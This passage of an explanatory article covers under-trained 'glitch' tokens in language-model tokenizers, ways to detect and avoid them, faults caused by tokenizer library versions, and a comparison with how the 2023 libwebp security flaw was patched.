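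**Round-trip checks.** Decoding each vocabulary entry and encoding it again reveals unreachable tokens. This test needs no model and very little computing time. With it, Land and Bartolo found that the Gemma and Yi tokenizers contained special tokens for HTML tags that pre-tokenization always split up. The Gemma team released a fix, and 01.AI advised against using the "fast" version of Yi's tokenizer. The test can't find tokens that are reachable but rare in the training data, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp".

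**BPE-dropout.** Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita proposed this method in 2020. While preparing the training text, the tokenizer randomly skips some merges, so the model sees the same word split in several ways. In the toy vocabulary, a 10% chance of skipping each merge gives these results for "hats":

| Result | Chance |
|---|---|
| hats | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% |
| hat·s | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1% |
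| h·at·s | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9.0% |
| h·a·t·s | 10.0% |

With BPE-dropout, the fragment "at", which the model would otherwise never see in this text, appears in 9% of the occurrences of "hats". Tang and colleagues cite BPE-dropout as a way to make models more tolerant of non-canonical splits, so it might also make later repairs with substitutes more effective. But it can't help with a string that is missing from the training text, and nobody appears to have counted glitch tokens in a large model trained this way. It also increases the number of tokens, and so the compute needed for training. In this example, "hats" takes 1.56 tokens on average instead of one.

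**Removing unused fragments.** After building the vocabulary, a developer can encode a large sample of training text, count how often each entry occurs, and delete those that rarely occur. Deleting their merge rules too would repeat the "Infrastructure" problem, so the tokenizer can keep using " practition" as a step towards " practitioner" and split it into smaller pieces if it remains after merging. The deletion test by Chizhov and colleagues suggests that this barely worsens compression, but they did not train a new model with the smaller vocabulary to check whether the remaining entries were all well trained.

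Before starting the full training run, a developer can train a small model on part of the final training text and run Land and Bartolo's magikarp program on it. Chizhov and colleagues compared their tokenizers this way, training each model on 15.7 billion tokens, compared with several trillion for a large model.

Counting entries in a sample of the text takes even less computation, but it can overstate how many are under-trained. An entry missing from a sample of 10 billion tokens could still occur up to about 4,500 times in a training run of 15 trillion, which may be enough for the model to learn it.

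A model that reads raw bytes needs no merges, so no username or advertising phrase can become a vocabulary entry. It would read " SolidGoldMagikarp" as 18 common bytes. Some byte values never occur in valid text, but a developer can leave them out of the vocabulary or block them.

Models that read bytes directly are slower because they process about four times as many positions. English text has roughly four bytes for every token in a typical vocabulary. Land and Bartolo describe designs that recover some of the lost speed with special first and last layers, or by using less computation for some positions. Few developers had adopted these designs by 2024, and nearly all large models still used a vocabulary of merged strings.

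## Reused tokenizers compared with shared parsing libraries

Developers who reuse a tokenizer usually reuse both a vocabulary file and the software that applies it. The software resembles a parsing library, which many programs share to turn raw bytes into something usable, such as a picture. A flaw in a parsing library can affect every program that contains it, and software companies have established ways to distribute fixes. The comparison fits tokenizer software well but vocabularies only in part.

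### The software and the file

Hugging Face's tokenizers library contains code for BPE and similar algorithms but no vocabulary. According to Hugging Face, it works with any language model. To encode text for Llama 3, the library loads a file with Llama 3's tokens, merge rules and settings, such as the pattern for splitting text into chunks. It loads a different file for OLMo.

Because the software and the vocabulary are separate, developers can replace the software and keep the vocabulary, and speed is a growing reason to do so. According to *tokenizers v1* (Zucker, September 2026), an article with measurements of version 1 of the library, tokenization used to take little time compared with running the model. As models get faster, it can slow training on huge datasets or services with many simultaneous requests.

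fastokens, a package that promises faster encoding, can take over this work for an existing model with one line of code. The example in Docs.rs' *fastokens 0.1.0* encodes "Hello, world!" with the tokenizer of an Nvidia model and checks that the result is 22177, 1044, 4304 and 1033. A replacement is safe only if it gives the same numbers as the software used in training, because the model learned from those numbers.

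### A software fault: OLMo's spaces and line breaks

OLMo reuses the GPT-NeoX vocabulary, which has ordinary entries that combine spaces with line breaks, as well as extra tokens for runs of several spaces. Over 200 of the combined entries are unreachable, apparently because the extra tokens take precedence.

According to *Input sequences* in the Hugging Face library's documentation, the BPE step never processes special tokens that a developer has added. The added tokens for spaces seem to get similar priority. Suppose a text contains a line break followed by four spaces, as indented code often does, and the vocabulary has one entry for this whole string. The library cuts out the added token for four spaces first, so BPE receives only the line break and cannot build the longer entry.

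Many of the unreachable entries occurred in OLMo's training text, so the software must have handled at least some of these strings differently then. Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute told Land and Bartolo that a breaking change in version 0.14 of the tokenizers library was part of the cause. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of tokenizers*, a copy of the release notes, lists a rework of added tokens among the breaking changes in 0.14.0. That rework is probably the relevant change, although the notes don't describe its effect on any particular model.

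As a result, the same OLMo model can receive different token IDs for the same text, depending on which version of the library is installed. Land and Bartolo do not report how much this affects the model's answers. The harm may be small, since the model has probably learned the separate tokens for a line break and for several spaces.

The library's maintainers can undo a mistake for everyone with a new release. According to Debian's copy of the project's *CHANGELOG.md*, the maintainers withdrew version 0.12.0 and reversed its breaking change in 0.12.1. The rework in 0.14.0 was deliberate, so they had less reason to reverse it. OLMo's users could install an older version, or the Allen Institute could adjust the tokenizer file.

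Similar faults can arise when two programs implement the same tokenizer. Version 4 of Hugging Face's Transformers library had a "slow" Python version and a "fast" Rust version for every model, and differences between them caused subtle bugs. In StableLM2, for example, the digit-splitting rule should have made cl100k's multi-digit tokens unreachable, but Land and Bartolo found that a configuration error still let the tokenizer produce them. It could therefore have split the year 2023 into "202" and "3", although "202" was untrained. Disabling the slow version fixed the error. In the Yi tokenizer, the fast version had the fault. Version 5 of Transformers uses the Rust code by default for most models, which makes such mismatches much less likely.

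### A vocabulary fault: Cohere's flags

The English-flag tokens in Cohere's Command R vocabulary came from an open-source program for reading Wikipedia pages, which turns pictures of flags into emoji. Unicode represents the English flag as a black flag followed by six invisible "tag" characters. The first five spell "gbeng", for Great Britain and England, and the sixth marks the end. Each of the seven characters takes four bytes, so one flag is 28 bytes long.

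Land and Bartolo, both then at Cohere, found several pieces of such sequences among the tokens that contain only part of a character. They submitted a correction to the program, and the project released the fix.

The corrected program produces cleaner text for new tokenizers, but it doesn't change Command R's vocabulary, where the flag tokens still have their IDs and their rows in the embedding table. Updating the program also won't remove the tokens from any other company's vocabulary that was built from the faulty text.

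This fault began as an ordinary bug in shared code. It became permanent when the text passed through BPE, because the tokenizer file stores the resulting strings, not the program that produced them. If someone had noticed the error before Cohere built the tokenizer, fixing the code would have been enough.

### The libwebp flaw of 2023

libwebp is Google's open-source library for reading and writing WebP images, a common format on the web. A flaw in it became public in September 2023 as CVE-2023-4863, its number in the international catalogue of security flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023), a copy of the record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes the flaw as an out-of-bounds write.

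A program that decodes an image reserves a block of memory for the data. An attacker could use a specially made WebP image to make libwebp write past the end of that block and overwrite whatever was stored next to it. Such errors can let an attacker take control of a program. The victim only had to open a web page. OSV's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023) gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10, and the developers of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, rated it critical.

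*CVE-2023-4863* (2023), cve.yack.one's copy of the US government's record, lists affected products that have little in common except that they can process WebP images. They include the browsers Chrome, Firefox and Edge, the email program Thunderbird, Microsoft Teams, the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora, NetApp's software for managing data storage, and Seequent Leapfrog, a program for modelling underground rock.

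The correction to the library was a single release, libwebp 1.3.2, but it reached users through many separate updates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2023 | Google announces a corrected version of Chrome |
| 12 September | The official record appears |
| 13 September | The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds the flaw to its list of those that attackers already exploit |
| September | Gentoo, a Linux distribution, publishes its first notice |
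| 29 September | NetApp publishes a notice |
| 4 October | CISA's deadline for applying the vendors' corrections |
| January 2024 | Gentoo publishes another notice |

In an entry reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2023-4863*, CISA warned that the flaw could affect any application that used the WebP software. It told users to apply the vendor's correction or, if none was available, stop using the product. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-4863* links to the notices from Gentoo and NetApp, among other pages.

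OSV lists 90 notices from software distributors under 16 labels, including 23 each from Red Hat and openSUSE. These notices show how much work remains after maintainers fix a shared library. The total is not the number of affected products, because one distributor can issue several notices for different packages or versions.

### Point by point

The table treats tokenizer software and vocabulary files separately, because they resemble libwebp to different degrees.

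| | libwebp before 1.3.2 | Tokenizer software | Vocabulary file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inherits the flaw? | Products that include the faulty code | Users who install the faulty version and load a tokenizer it affects | Every model that uses the file gets the entry, but only some mishandle it |
| Does one discovery expose every user? | Largely, until they update | Yes, for the same version and tokenizer file | No, it supplies strings to try on each model |
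| How uniform is the effect? | The same image triggers the same faulty write | The same text gives the same wrong numbers, but models react differently | It varies between models and between prompts |
| Who can fix it? | The maintainers, then each vendor | The maintainers, or a user who changes version | Whoever controls a model's weights or the token numbers it receives |
| How fast? | Days for Chrome, longer for some products | As soon as users install a good version | Hours of computing for each checkpoint, once someone decides to do it |

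A developer can tell from the version number whether a copy of libwebp contains the flaw, unless a distributor has added the fix to an older version. A developer can also easily check whether a vocabulary contains a particular token by comparing two files, but this doesn't show whether the model has learned the token. Among models that use GPT-NeoX's vocabulary, the number of confirmed under-trained tokens ranges from 10 to 178.

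An image that makes one program write outside its memory block will probably do the same in another program with the same libwebp code. An attacker may have to adapt the image to gain control of each program, because programs arrange their memory differently. A glitch token found in one model is weaker evidence that another model will mishandle it. Strings from open models also caused glitches in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Land and Bartolo had to test them on each model.

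Tokenizer software gives the same token numbers for the same text every time, so an engineer can compare its output before and after an update. A fixed set of test texts, with the token numbers from the original training software, would catch a change like the one in 0.14 if the texts covered enough combinations of spaces and line breaks. An under-trained entry causes an error inside the model even though the tokenizer's output is correct, and a different prompt may avoid the error.

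Google could fix libwebp without anyone having to change their images, because the new version still read the same format and programs could switch to it. OpenAI has no comparable way to fix cl100k for everyone. If it deleted " ForCanBeConverted" from its own file, Llama 3 and Qwen would keep their copies. If Meta then adopted the new file for an existing Llama model, the remaining tokens would have to keep their old IDs, and the model would have to process the deleted string as several shorter tokens.

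A vocabulary is closer to a file format than to the program that reads it, because a model's weights depend on the vocabulary's entries and their numbering. Each checkpoint therefore needs its own repair, such as its own GlitchPatch table. A repair made for Llama does not fix Vicuna, whose weights have changed in further training.

For the same reason, updating tokenizer software carries a risk that updating libwebp does not. If a bug in the splitting rules existed throughout training, the model learned from the faulty splits, and fixing the bug afterwards would give it token sequences that were rare in training. It is then safer to keep the version used in training, even if it has a known fault. Land and Bartolo recommend processing text identically when building the tokenizer, training the model and running it.

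Repairing a checkpoint takes little computing time. The larger obstacle is that somebody has to look for the glitch tokens and decide to repair them. Companies learn about flaws in libraries from security databases, and CISA set a deadline for patching libwebp. No equivalent system seems to exist for vocabulary entries. The closest substitute is the reports that Land and Bartolo publish for each model they test, which developers have to find and read themselves.

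Companies can also replace the model with one that has a new vocabulary, as OpenAI probably did with ChatGPT in 2023. The new vocabulary can also contain under-trained entries, and anyone who has downloaded an older model still has the old entries.

### Where the comparison misleads

Attackers were already exploiting the libwebp flaw when CISA listed it, and the flaw could endanger a whole computer. A glitch token usually makes a model output a wrong word or a faulty copy. The likelihood of an error also varies by prompt, and a model may give the correct string a 90% chance in one prompt and 30% in another. Calling every model that contains cl100k's entries "vulnerable" would greatly overstate the danger to its users.

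Another objection is that the tokens aren't flaws in the shared file. libwebp's code was wrong whichever program included it, whereas a vocabulary entry becomes a problem only when a developer trains a model on text that hardly contains the string. This happened with " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J but apparently not in GPT-2. By this argument, each developer creates the defect through the choice of training text instead of inheriting it from the shared file.

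Someone who thinks of a vocabulary as a library might test a new model only on a list of known bad strings and stop when it passes. The list would miss any other strings that the new model's training text left out. A company might also reject a useful vocabulary because an earlier model failed on some of its entries, even if the company's own training text contains those strings often enough for a new model to learn them.

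This argument is convincing for complete strings from one source, such as usernames. It is weaker for fragments such as "FFIRMED", because the shared merge rules keep them rare in any ordinary training text, so a developer who reuses the tokenizer file inherits the problem. Developers should therefore check the vocabulary and then test the trained model.

The milder effect of weak tokens is also partly offset by how long they last. Installing a corrected browser in September 2023 removed the libwebp flaw from that program. A weak token remains as long as people use the checkpoint, and it can pass into new models built from the same weights. Old copies of libwebp can also survive for years in products that nobody updates, but an engineer who finds one can usually replace it without rebuilding everything that depends on it.
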